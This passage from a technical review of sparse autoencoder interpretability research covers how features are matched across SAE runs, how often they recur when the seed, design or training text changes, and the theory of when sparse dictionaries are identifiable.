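No entry is negative, so a pairing that uses only zeros has the lowest possible total. The only such pairing here is 1→2, 2→3, 3→1. When the zeros don't yet contain a complete pairing, the algorithm keeps adjusting rows and columns until they do.

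Matching features still takes a lot of computation. EleutherAI, Paulo and Belrose's research group, reported in an earlier blog post that matching two SAEs with about 131,000 features each took eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory. The time grows with the cube of the number of features, so doubling that number would make matching take about eight times as long.

### Nearest-neighbour matching

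A method that needs less compute matches each feature in A to its most similar direction in B, and lets several features in A share the same match. In the example, A1 and A2 both match B2, and A3 matches B1. Gerasimov and colleagues use this method because it lets them score single features across many SAEs with little compute.

The two methods classify A2 differently. Under a common rule, a feature is shared if its match has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and an orphan otherwise. A2 is an orphan under one-to-one matching, which pairs it with B3 at 0.60, but shared under nearest-neighbour matching, which pairs it with B2 at 0.80. The nearest-neighbour result also depends on which run the search starts from. All three features in A have a neighbour in B above 0.7, but B3 has none in A, since its closest match is A2 at 0.60.

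A feature like A2 may have no correct match in SAE B. If B2 and B3 are at right angles, then A2 is exactly 0.8 of B2 plus 0.6 of B3, because 0.80² + 0.60² = 1. SAE B can then represent everything A2 represents, but no single feature in it is equivalent to A2.

On real SAEs, the choice between nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching makes little difference. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two methods matched nearly the same set of features: the number matched by both, divided by the number matched by at least one, was 0.978. Paulo and Belrose found that most features had the same similarity under both methods, and the share of features above their threshold hardly changed. Where nearest-neighbour matching gave a higher similarity, the nearest feature already had another partner, as B2 does in the example. The choice could matter more for dictionaries of unequal size, because one-to-one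 matching has to leave some features in the larger dictionary without a partner, however similar they are to features in the smaller one.

In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise that can match one feature to several. Their method is a form of optimal transport, a mathematical technique for finding the most efficient way to move a quantity from one set of places to another. It gives each feature a weight proportional to its average squared strength, then moves the weights of SAE A onto those of SAE B, with a larger penalty for moving weight between dissimilar features. If A has one feature that B splits into two, active on separate inputs and carrying 64% and 36% of the original's squared strength, one-to-one matching must leave out one half. If these were the only three features, optimal transport would send 64% of the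 original's weight to one half and 36% to the other. In a full dictionary, other features also send and receive weight, so the fractions are harder to interpret.

### What counts as the same feature

A cosine similarity of 0.7 is far above chance. In the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, a random direction's closest match among 32,768 other random directions would typically have a similarity of about 0.15. But 0.7 is also far from identity, because two directions with that similarity are 46 degrees apart, and only about half of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

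Paulo and Belrose add a second condition by running the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder rows. They count a feature as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7. By this rule, A1 and A3 in the example would be shared if the encoder matching gave them the same partners and also met this threshold, while A2 would be an orphan regardless of the encoder rows.

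The second condition makes sense because, as Suvorikova and colleagues prove, neither a feature's direction nor the rule for when it is active constrains the other, even when both SAEs reconstruct their inputs perfectly. Suppose every activation vector has the form (z, z), with z positive, and both SAEs use the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). One SAE's feature for (1, 0) is then active on exactly the same inputs, and equally strongly, as the other SAE's feature for (0, 1), though their directions are at right angles. Conversely, two features can have the same direction and never be active on the same input. Comparing encoder rows only indirectly tests whether two features are active on the same inputs, because the biases, and in a TopK SAE the competing features, also affect when a feature is active.

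EleutherAI's comparison supports the threshold. Features whose encoder and decoder matchings agreed had an average similarity of 0.72, against 0.33 for the rest, and a cutoff of 0.7 excluded more than 99% of the features whose matchings disagreed. Song and colleagues tested whether similar directions also have similar meanings. They generated descriptions for matched features from two runs and had a language model rate how close the descriptions were on a scale from 1 to 10. Feature pairs with a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7. Each average comes from only 20 pairs, but the drop is large.

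Agreement between the two matchings is weak evidence without the threshold, because it only shows that a feature has the same best available partner in both. Ghosh and colleagues compared two SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, one trained on 5 million tokens and the other on 500 million. The matchings agreed for 66.6% of the features, but only 2.2% also passed the 0.7 threshold on both sides.

The percentage of features counted as shared depends heavily on the exact threshold. When Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 50 million and 500 million tokens for Qwen3-8B, another open model, 73% of the features counted as shared at a threshold of 0.3, 49% at 0.5 and 18% at 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold for several SAE designs and found that the order of the designs from least to most stable stayed the same. A reported share of recurring features therefore means little without the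 matching rule, but comparisons under one rule can still be informative.

None of these rules tests whether two matched features do the same thing in the network. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) addresses this by comparing the effects of removing each one.

### A single score for two dictionaries

Song and colleagues summarise the agreement between two dictionaries in one number, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For dictionaries A and A′ with m features each, it is

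PW-MCC(A, A′) = (1/m) max_π Σᵢ |aᵢ · a′_π(i)| / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖a′_π(i)‖)

The maximum is over all one-to-one pairings π, and the Hungarian algorithm finds it. The fraction is the absolute value of the cosine similarity. In the example, the score is 2.47 / 3 = 0.82. Averaging each A feature's similarity to its nearest neighbour in B gives 0.89 instead, because A2 can then be matched to B2 even though another A feature is too.

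PW-MCC has no threshold, which avoids an arbitrary choice, but the score doesn't show how the similarities are distributed. A score of 0.82 could come from a dictionary in which every feature has a partner with similarity 0.82, or from one in which 80% of the features match perfectly and the rest have partners at 0.10. The score therefore can't be compared with a percentage of shared features.

The formula also counts opposite directions as a perfect match. It comes from independent component analysis, a method for separating mixed signals, in which the sign of a recovered signal is arbitrary. In their theoretical argument, Song and colleagues also assume an encoder whose strengths can be negative. In an ordinary SAE, however, strengths are never negative, so a feature with direction d and one with direction −d push the activations in opposite ways. A cautious user of the score would check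 that matched pairs have positive similarities.

### When indices do line up

Indices can carry over between SAEs initialized with the same weights. Feature 500 then starts with the same encoder row and decoder direction in both, and if training doesn't move it too far, the two trained features may still resemble each other. A new seed would change the starting weights and remove this correspondence.

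The most widely used example is *Gemma Scope*, a collection of open JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024). Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the collection used the same random seed. But besides coming from different layers, the SAEs were not all trained on the same data in the same order, because some training jobs ran faster than others.

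The shared seed complicates *Mechanistic Permutability*, in which Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) used Gemma Scope to trace features from one layer of Gemma 2 to the next. They paired features one-to-one to minimize the squared difference between the weights. Squared differences depend on length, so they first used the scaling symmetry to rescale each feature. They divided its encoder row and bias by its threshold, multiplied its decoder direction by that threshold, and set the threshold to 1. This leaves the output unchanged and makes the decoder direction's length equal to the smallest contribution the feature can make when active. The matching found many pairs with similar descriptions in the later layers, but almost none in the first ten.

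Paulo and Belrose suspect that these positive results depend on the shared seed. Starting from the same seed could have made the dictionaries more alike than independent training would have. It did not simply preserve the numbering, since Balagansky and colleagues got a high error when they paired features by index. Repeating the matching on SAEs with different seeds would show how much of the similarity between layers comes from the model.

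Two features can share an index even when they no longer resemble each other. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of matched pairs from SAEs trained on 5 million and 500 million tokens, and in two of them both features have the same index. With random numbering, the chance of this would be about one in 90 million for a dictionary of 16,384 features, the smaller of the two sizes they used, so the SAEs very probably had the same starting weights. Feature 1,507 is active on comparative adjectives and adverbs in both SAEs. Feature 2,782 responds to the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions in one SAE and to mathematical formatting and LaTeX code in the other, and the similarity between the two versions is below 0.2. Unrelated directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a small similarity left over from the shared starting weights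 could be enough to match them. This may also help explain why the encoder and decoder matchings agreed on many more features than passed the threshold.

### How to cite a feature

An index identifies a feature only if the exact SAE it came from is also given. "Gemma 2 2B, layer 12, feature 4,071" is ambiguous because Gemma Scope has SAEs of seven sizes for that layer's residual stream, two for its attention output and two for its MLP output. Each of these eleven combinations comes in several versions with different sparsity, so the citation could refer to more than twenty unrelated features.

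A usable citation therefore names the model (base or instruction-tuned), the layer and the place within it, the SAE release, the dictionary size and sparsity, and the feature's index. The dictionary size and sparsity identify one set of weights within the release. The layer number needs care because Lieberum and colleagues count from zero, so their layer 12 is the thirteenth. For a privately trained SAE, the index is useless to anyone else unless the weights are public. Publishing the feature's encoder row, bias and decoder direction at least lets others search their own dictionaries for a match. A claim that the feature recurs should also give its index in the other SAE, the matching rule and the similarity, as in "feature 1,817, matched one-to-one with feature 66 of the second run at 0.97".

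## How many features recur when only the random seed changes

Two SAEs that differ only in their random seed can share most of their features or fewer than a third of them. The share depends on the model, the dictionary size, the SAE design, the length of training, and the rule for counting two features as the same.

### Two seeds, then nine

Paulo and Belrose trained their two SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M, using the first 8 billion tokens of Pythia's training data. Both were TopK SAEs with 32,768 features. The two SAEs shared 42% of their features under the strict rule, which uses both the encoder rows and the decoder directions.

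Two SAEs are too few to tell whether the other 58% of features are unique to one run or just missing from the second. Paulo and Belrose therefore trained seven more SAEs with new seeds and the same data order, and compared all 36 pairs of the nine. On average, about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

That number is much higher than it would be if every feature were equally likely to recur. If each had a 42% chance of appearing in another run, the chance of being absent from all eight would be 0.58⁸, or about 1%. So features must differ greatly in how likely they are to recur, with some appearing in nearly every run and others in hardly any.

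The share of features found in only one SAE fell slowly as more seeds were added. A curve that levels off above zero fitted this decline significantly better than one that keeps falling towards zero, which suggests that some features would still appear in only one SAE however many were trained. This is an extrapolation from only nine runs.

The lowest overlap was in the largest model in the study, Meta's Llama 3 8B. Two SAEs trained on one of its MLPs, with about 131,000 features each, shared only 30% of their features.

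### The chance that a feature reappears

Gerasimov and colleagues trained enough SAEs to estimate each feature's chance of recurring. In their main experiment, they trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, using a billion tokens of web text for each. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with 64 active per token. Every run used the same activations in the same order, so the runs differed only in their starting weights.

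They chose one SAE as the anchor and looked for each of its features in the other 95. A feature counted as present if the other SAE had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The estimated reappearance probability of feature i is then

p̂ᵢ = (number of other SAEs with a match for feature i) / 95

For example, a feature with a match in 76 of the other 95 SAEs has an estimate of 0.80. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its estimate is at least 0.95 (a match in 91 or more SAEs) and unstable if it is at most 0.05 (a match in four or fewer). With 95 comparisons, the standard error of an estimate is at most about 0.05.

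The mean reappearance probability was about 0.75. About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable. The remaining 38% fell between the two cutoffs, and more than a thousand of these were just short of stable, with estimates from 0.90 to 0.95. The distribution has a large peak near 1 and a smaller one near 0, as expected from the calculation from the nine Pythia SAEs.

The mean of 75% can also be read as the share of features that the anchor has in common with a typical second SAE, so it is more comparable to the 42% for Pythia than the stable share of 52%, which uses a stricter criterion. Several differences could contribute to the gap between GPT-2 and Pythia. The GPT-2 dictionaries were half as large and came from the residual stream instead of an MLP, and the matching rule ignored the encoder rows.

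SAE training does not always produce high recurrence. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, and most features were unstable across a wide range of similarity thresholds. SAEs for this untrained network could still get high detection scores, so the automated labels alone would not have revealed the difference.

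### Size, sparsity, training time and layer

In Paulo and Belrose's experiments on Pythia, SAEs with larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features across seeds, as did TopK SAEs with a larger k. Longer training increased the overlap. The overlap was nearly constant across the middle layers but lower in the early layers and the last one. In GPT-2 and SmolLM, SAEs trained on MLPs overlapped more than those trained on the residual stream, but in Pythia they did not.

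Gerasimov and colleagues also found that a larger k makes features less stable. Raising k from 32 to 80 on GPT-2 increased the share of unstable features from 5% to 12% and cut the share of stable ones from 62% to 50%. Reconstruction improved over the same range, so choosing k by reconstruction error alone tends to give a less reproducible dictionary.

Their results for dictionary size are less uniform than the Pythia trend. Four of the nine combinations of model and layer show the range:

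| Model and layer | Unstable, 16,384 features | Unstable, 65,536 features | Stable, 16,384 features | Stable, 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 22% | 9% | 34% | 39% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3% | 4% | 48% | 43% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 6% | 47% | 51% | 32% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.5% | 2% | 68% | 51% |

Quadrupling the dictionary lowered the stable share in seven of the nine cases, which broadly supports Paulo and Belrose. The unstable share, however, rose in five cases and fell in four. It jumped to 47% on Pythia, while no other case exceeded 11% at that size. Small differences in these results deserve little weight. For layer 7 of GPT-2 with 16,384 features, these experiments give 8% unstable and 45% stable, against 10% and 52% in the main comparison, and Gerasimov and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

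Dictionary size may account for part of the drop in shared features on Llama. Paulo and Belrose observed that smaller models tend to have more shared features, but their Llama SAEs were also four times as large as their main Pythia ones. Larger models don't necessarily have less reproducible features. Gemma 2 2B has more than ten times as many parameters as GPT-2 or Pythia-160M, yet its unstable share never exceeded about 4% at any of the three layers and three dictionary sizes.

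Gerasimov and colleagues trained their main GPT-2 SAEs on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell early on and then levelled off at about 8%. The share of stable features was still rising at 10 billion tokens, but more and more slowly, so additional training mainly made intermediate features more reliable. They measured this plateau for only one layer, one value of k and one dictionary size.

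### What stable and unstable features respond to

Unstable features are active less often than stable ones, on an average of 0.18% of tokens versus 0.44% in the main GPT-2 experiment. Song and colleagues found the same pattern in TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M. They matched the features of two runs one-to-one and sorted the pairs by how often both features were active. The average similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest pairs, which were active on fewer than 2.4 tokens per million, to 0.96 for the most frequent.

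How often a feature is active doesn't determine whether it will recur. Paulo and Belrose's most frequently active features were in all nine SAEs and their least active ones were in only one, but many orphans were active more often than features shared by all nine. Song and colleagues' rarest group, which contained only 127 pairs, also varied widely, with a mean of 0.51 and a standard deviation of 0.28.

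Gerasimov and colleagues also examined the variety of tokens that activate each feature. Some unstable features respond to punctuation and formatting, and others to word fragments. Stable features range from representing a single word or a tight group of synonyms to representing broader ideas that many words can express.

The automated labels differ in the same way. One unstable feature has the label "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", and another responds to words containing "cran", as in "cranberries" and "cranium". Stable features include one for the phrase "no longer" and related expressions, one for reflexive pronouns, and one for words about peace and calm. Gerasimov and colleagues counted keywords in the labels, leaving out features with detection scores of 0.7 or below:

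| Word in the label | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 5.2% |
| "letter" | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 32.0% |
| "construction" | 0.8% | 6.0% |

In a further test, GPT-5 received 50 example labels from each group, without being told what distinguished the groups, and then correctly classified 88 of 100 more.

Even so, a label is a poor guide to whether a particular feature will recur, because stable features are much more common. In the keyword count, "substring" appears in the labels of about 400 of the 1,020 unstable features and about 740 of the 6,547 stable ones, so a feature with that word in its label is still more likely to be stable. GPT-5's test set contained equal numbers of stable and unstable features, so its 88% accuracy doesn't mean that 88% of the features it classifies as unstable in a real dictionary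 are actually unstable.

Orphans can also have accurate labels. Paulo and Belrose generated labels for every feature in two of their Pythia SAEs and tested each on 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages. The average detection score was 0.72. Features found in more SAEs tended to score higher, but a significant fraction of those found in only one SAE also scored high. The feature for country names in Supreme Court citations scored 0.87. Another orphan, active on "the" and similar words in licences, disclaimers and court documents, scored 0.91. Its partner was a poorly described punctuation feature with a similarity of 0.27.

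Paulo and Belrose selected these examples because the label in the first SAE scored well and the label in the second did not, so the examples are not typical orphans. But they show that a single run can miss a pattern that people can easily describe. If a researcher finds no feature for legal boilerplate in one dictionary, the model may still represent legal boilerplate.

### Whether L1 training gives more stable features than TopK

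Paulo and Belrose report that earlier work by Braun and colleagues and by Leask and colleagues found that SAEs trained on GPT-2 with different seeds shared more than 90% of their features. Those SAEs had smaller dictionaries than Paulo and Belrose's and used ReLU instead of TopK.

Paulo and Belrose's own tests suggest that both differences matter. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. This held for standard ReLU SAEs and for gated ones, which compute separately whether a feature is active and how strongly.

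Gerasimov and colleagues compared more designs at the same layer of GPT-2, all with 16,384 features. One of them, HierarchicalTopK, trains a single SAE to reconstruct activations well at several values of k.

| Design | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 62% |
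| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 50% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 72% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60% |

The L1 design is by far the most stable, but its reconstructions are worse. At about 60 active features, it leaves 16.7% of the variation unexplained, compared with 10.8% for TopK. Worse reconstruction doesn't fully explain this stability, though. The L1 SAE with 91 active features and the TopK SAE with 32 have almost the same explained variance, yet the L1 SAE's share of unstable features is one ninth of the TopK SAE's. But the L1 SAE needs nearly three times as many active features per token to reach that level of explained variance.

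JumpReLU offers a better compromise than TopK on these measurements. With 93 active features, it explains as much variance as TopK does with 80, but its share of unstable features is only a third as large.

Song and colleagues found the opposite ranking. They tested SAEs on synthetic data with 16 true features in eight dimensions, three of them active in each vector. The average similarity between the learned and true directions was 0.97 for TopK and 0.63 for a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty. They also trained SAEs on two language models and compared runs by PW-MCC, the average similarity of features under the best one-to-one pairing. TopK scored 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.79 on Gemma-2-2B, while the L1 design scored 0.47 and 0.57. Because TopK scored higher on both synthetic data and real activations, the type of data alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

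The synthetic result is weak evidence about language models because the conditions were unusually favourable to TopK. The SAE had exactly as many features as the data, and k equalled the true number of active features. When Song and colleagues gave TopK SAEs 160 features for data with only 80, the learned directions still had a similarity of 0.95 to the true ones, but the similarity between runs was only 0.77. With 80 SAE features for 800 true ones, the similarity between runs fell to 0.60.

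The feature strengths in the synthetic data may also have disadvantaged the L1 design. Song and colleagues drew them from a Gaussian distribution, so about half were negative. A ReLU SAE would need two opposite directions to cover both signs of one true feature, and it had only 16 directions for 16 true features. If the TopK encoder in the experiment kept negative values, as the one in their proof does, part of the gap between 0.97 and 0.63 comes from how the two designs handle signs.

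Only part of the apparent conflict between the language-model results comes from comparing an average similarity with a share of features. The results for TopK are fairly close. About 83% of Song and colleagues' matched pairs on Pythia had a similarity above 0.58, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that an average of 75% of features on GPT-2 had a match above 0.7.

The results conflict for the L1 design. If 81% of an SAE's features recur in at least 95% of other runs, then on average at least 77% of its features have a match of 0.7 or better in any one run. Even if the rest had a similarity of zero, the average would be at least 0.54. Song and colleagues' 0.47 on Pythia is below that, so the two L1 results would differ under either metric. Dictionary size can't explain the difference either, because both studies used 16,384 features.

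Dead features are a more likely explanation. Song and colleagues report that many matched pairs in their L1 SAE had a similarity near zero, which they attribute to dead features. A feature that dies early is unlikely to resemble anything in another run. Gerasimov and colleagues used an auxiliary loss to revive dead features, and only 0.3% of their L1 features were unstable, so hardly any can have been dead. If the live features in Song and colleagues' L1 SAE had an average similarity of 0.85 and the dead ones 0.10, roughly half the dictionary would have to be dead to bring the average down to 0.47. Computing PW-MCC on the live features alone would test this explanation.

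The choice of settings may also have contributed to TopK's higher score. Song and colleagues tried several sparsity settings for each design and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC, instead of comparing designs at equal sparsity. On Pythia, the best TopK SAE had k = 20, the smallest value they tried, and a small k favours stability in both of the other studies. The best L1 penalty was the largest they tried, so a larger one might have scored higher. But on Gemma, the best settings for both designs were well inside the range tried, and TopK still scored higher.

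The most plausible reading is that L1 training gives more reproducible features than TopK, but worse reconstruction, when nearly all of the L1 features stay alive, and that it loses its advantage in reproducibility when many of them die. A claim that one design is "more stable" therefore needs to include the share of dead features, the sparsity and the explained variance.

### Changing the training text

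All of these comparisons hold the text fixed, which isolates the effect of the seed. Two research groups working independently would usually use different text as well as different seeds, and the difference in text appears to matter more.

In an informal experiment on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, a researcher trained TopK SAEs with 12,288 features and matched each decoder direction to its nearest neighbour in another SAE. With the same text and two different seeds, about 55% of the features matched. With different text, the share was much lower:

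| Training text of the two SAEs | Features matched |
|---|---|
| The Pile and RedPajama | 29% |
| OpenWebText and RedPajama | 24% |
| OpenWebText and TinyStories | 15% |
| The Pile and TinyStories | 11% |
| TinyStories and RedPajama | 6% |

An SAE trained on TinyStories unsurprisingly has little in common with one trained on web pages, because TinyStories consists of short, simple children's stories. The first two rows are more informative, because The Pile, OpenWebText and RedPajama are all broad collections that include a lot of web text. The feature overlap in those rows was still about half of the overlap between two seeds. By comparison, changing k from 16 to 64 on OpenWebText left 43% of the features matched, and replacing TopK with BatchTopK left 54%.

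The exact percentages are uncertain because the experiment covers one small model and compares only one pair of seeds for each dictionary size and text, but the gap between 55% and 29% is large. As Paulo and Belrose also found, larger dictionaries had a smaller share of features that matched between two seeds. On OpenWebText, that share fell from 83% with 3,072 features to 66% with 6,144 and 55% with 12,288.

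The SAEs nevertheless reconstructed activations from one another's text reasonably well. Different dictionaries can describe much the same activity with different features, so good reconstruction on new text doesn't show that an SAE trained on that text would have learned the same features. A feature that reappears in 95 SAEs trained on one collection of web pages is robust to changes in the seed, but an SAE trained on another collection could still lack it.

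## Why independent runs settle on different features

Paulo and Belrose attribute seed dependence to the SAE's loss function, which is non-convex and has many local optima. A local optimum is a setting of the weights that no small change can improve. Training lowers the loss in small steps, so the random starting weights can determine which optimum it reaches.

A loss is convex if its value halfway between any two settings of the weights is never higher than the average of its values at those settings. Renumbering the features shows that an SAE's loss is not convex. For example, a ReLU SAE with zero biases could have two features, one with encoder row and decoder direction (1, 0) and the other with (0, 1) for both. It reconstructs the input (1, 0) exactly, and so does the same SAE with its features swapped. Halfway between these two settings of the weights, both features have encoder row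 and decoder direction (0.5, 0.5), so the output for (1, 0) is (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.5.

These two optima contain the same features in a different order. Non-convexity also allows optima with different features, but we can't infer from it how different they will be. Paulo and Belrose note that one might have expected more overlap than they found. They suggest that TopK adds to the problem because it is discontinuous. A tiny change in the weights can push one feature out of the top k and bring in another, which makes the reconstruction jump. This would fit their finding that L1 SAEs overlap more than TopK ones.

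Runs could end in different optima because most fail to reach a single best dictionary, or because several dictionaries are equally good. Better training would make the runs agree in the first case but not in the second. Which case applies depends on whether a set of activation vectors has only one sparse decomposition.

### When a sparse decomposition is unique

Even with a fixed dictionary, a vector can have several sparse codes. With the earlier directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the input (3, 4) has the codes (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5). A limit of two active features allows both codes, while a limit of one allows only (0, 0, 5).

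The spark condition rules out such ties. Let A be the matrix whose columns are the decoder directions. As Song and colleagues state the condition, A satisfies it at sparsity level k if, for any two codes f and f′ with at most k non-zero entries each,

Af = Af′ implies f = f′

The difference f − f′ has at most 2k non-zero entries, so the condition means that in any group of up to 2k directions, none is a weighted sum of the others. The three directions above satisfy it for k = 1, because no two of them are parallel, but not for k = 2, because (0.6, 0.8) is a weighted sum of the other two. The condition can hold only if 2k is no larger than the number of dimensions. An SAE with 64 active features and 768 dimensions is well within this limit, since 2k is 128.

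The spark condition makes the codes unique once the dictionary is known. Song and colleagues also adapt a theorem under which the dictionary itself is unique. For d features and sparsity level k, there is a set of

n = k × C(d, k)²

codes with the following property, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of d. Suppose two dictionaries satisfy the spark condition, and both reproduce the n vectors built from these codes exactly, using at most k features each time. Then the dictionaries are the same except for the order and scaling of their features. The theorem matters because it applies even when there are more features than dimensions, a case in which some researchers had dismissed the hope of consistent features.

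Song and colleagues argue that TopK training pushes SAEs toward meeting the theorem's premises, but SAEs trained on real activations still fall short of them in several ways.

The theorem requires perfect reconstruction, but the GPT-2 TopK SAEs with 64 active features left 10.8% of the variation unexplained. Many different dictionaries might reach that level of error.

TopK ensures that a code has at most k active features. The theorem also requires exact sparsity in the activation vectors themselves, meaning that each is a sum of at most k directions from a dictionary of the chosen size. Nobody knows whether this holds for a real network at any k and dictionary size.

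The theorem's guarantee requires enough varied data. For synthetic data with 16 features and three active at a time, its formula gives 3 × 560² = 940,800 vectors. Song and colleagues used 50,000, and TopK still recovered the true directions closely, so the theorem's number is sufficient but not necessary. But for 16,384 features with 64 active, the formula gives about 10³⁶³ vectors, compared with a billion training tokens. Ordinary text also contains only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of features.

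Song and colleagues derive the spark condition by assuming that the encoder E recovers every k-sparse code f from its decoded vector Af, so that E(Af) = f. If two k-sparse codes f and f′ decode to the same vector, they must then be equal, because f = E(Af) = E(Af′) = f′. But the reconstruction loss measures how closely encoding and then decoding an activation vector returns the original vector. Even perfect reconstruction guarantees E(Af) = f only for the codes that the encoder produces on its training data, while the spark condition concerns all k-sparse codes.

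### The same dictionary with different codes

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that two runs could learn identical dictionaries and still represent the same input with different features. Their proof constructs a dictionary with redundant directions. A small version has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and allows at most k = 2 active features per input. The input (7, 7) equals both 7(1, 0) + 7(0, 1) and 5(0.8, 0.6) + 5(0.6, 0.8). Each code reconstructs the input exactly with two features, but the two codes have no feature in common.

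The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist. It does not show that SAEs learn them, and the alternative encoder in the proof only has to be continuous, so ordinary training might never find it. To measure how close a real dictionary comes to this kind of redundancy, Nelson and colleagues use the restricted isometry property, a condition from the theory of recovering signals from limited measurements. A dictionary D has this property at level δ if every k-sparse code z satisfies

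(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

The isometry condition means that decoding a code hardly changes its length. Applying it to the difference between two codes, which can have up to 2k non-zero entries, shows whether they could be confused. In the example, the difference is (7, 7, −5, −5). Its squared length is 148, but it decodes to zero, so the lower bound fails for every δ below 1. The spark condition rules out only cases like this one, where different codes decode to exactly the same vector. With a small δ, the isometry condition also rules out clearly different codes that decode to nearly the same vector, which matters when reconstruction is imperfect.

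Checking every combination is impossible, because there are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 features out of 4,096. Nelson and colleagues therefore propose an approximate restricted isometry property, which covers only combinations that arise from the data. Draw two inputs at random, and let S be the set of features active on at least one of them. The condition is

(1 − δ)‖z_S‖² ≤ ‖D_S z_S‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z_S‖²

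for every list of strengths z_S on those features, where D_S contains their directions. It must hold for practically every S that occurs.

They score a set S by

R(S) = (1/|S|) Σᵢ (λᵢ − 1)²

where the λ's are the eigenvalues of the table of dot products between the directions in S. For unit-length directions, the score has a simpler meaning. For each feature in S, add up its squared cosine similarities to the other features in S, and then average these totals. Perpendicular directions score 0, and 80 random directions in 768 dimensions would score about 79/768, or 0.10. A TopK SAE for Pythia-160M with 40 active features scored 0.18 on sets of this size, so features that respond to the same input overlap more than random directions do.

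Nelson and colleagues then prove that if two SAEs both have small reconstruction errors and satisfy the approximate condition, their dictionaries and codes are nearly the same, up to the order and sign of the features. The remaining differences shrink to zero as the errors do. The data must also be varied enough. For example, no two features can always occur together, because the data would then give no way to tell them apart. When the researchers later checked the proof in Lean, a system for verifying mathematics by computer, they found that one of their original assumptions about variety was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

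Their experiments compare codes as well as dictionaries. For two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, the matched directions had an average similarity of 0.81. But only 40% of the features active in either SAE were active in both, so for a typical token the SAEs shared about 23 of each SAE's 40 active features. Some of this disagreement arises because the dictionaries differ.

A synthetic experiment by Nelson and colleagues separates the two sources better. It used SAEs that allow negative strengths because the synthetic data required them. The matched directions had a similarity of 0.94, but the overlap between active sets was only 0.49. When the researchers kept the same dictionaries but replaced the encoders with a slower algorithm that picks features one at a time, the overlap rose to 0.91. The dictionaries therefore largely determined the right codes, but the SAEs' simple encoders failed to find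 them.

A more powerful encoder, which refines the code over several steps, nearly eliminated the error on the synthetic data and made both dictionaries and codes almost identical across runs. On Pythia, it had the lowest error of the four designs tested, but its dictionaries varied the most between runs, with an average similarity of 0.80. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining obstacle is optimisation.

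### Different axes for the same subspace

Suppose a network represents some property as a point on a circle, and every point is equally common. An SAE can code the circle exactly with four directions, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. It uses both directions along each axis because strengths can't be negative. The point at 30 degrees, (0.87, 0.50), gets a strength of 0.87 on the first direction and 0.50 on the second.

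Turning all four directions by 45 degrees gives a second dictionary. The same point now has a strength of 0.97 on the direction at 45 degrees and 0.26 on the one at 315 degrees, and the reconstruction is again exact. Both dictionaries use at most two features per point, and their average L1 penalty is the same because the points lie evenly around the circle. The loss is therefore equal for both dictionaries and for any other rotation of the four directions, so the one a run learns depends on the seed. This is basis ambiguity, in which the data determine the plane but not the axes that describe it.

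Each direction in one dictionary is 45 degrees from its nearest neighbour in the other, a cosine similarity of 0.707. This passes a matching threshold of 0.7, so all four features seem to recur. But the feature at 0 degrees is active on the half of the circle centred there, and its match is active on the half centred at 45 degrees, so on a quarter of the points only one of the two is active. No rotation makes the gap wider than 45 degrees, so this threshold can never detect the ambiguity in such a plane.

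Runs that represent the same subspace of three or more dimensions with different axes can appear to have no features in common. If an SAE uses six directions in three-dimensional space, two opposite ones along each axis, a direction midway between three of them has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 to each. In n dimensions, the corresponding value is 1/√n.

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this pattern in their 96 SAEs for GPT-2. They measured how many dimensions the unstable features spread over, using a quantity called effective rank. It starts from the singular values σ of the matrix of decoder directions, which measure how far the directions extend along each of a set of perpendicular axes fitted to them. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives shares p, and

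effective rank = exp(−Σₖ pₖ log pₖ)

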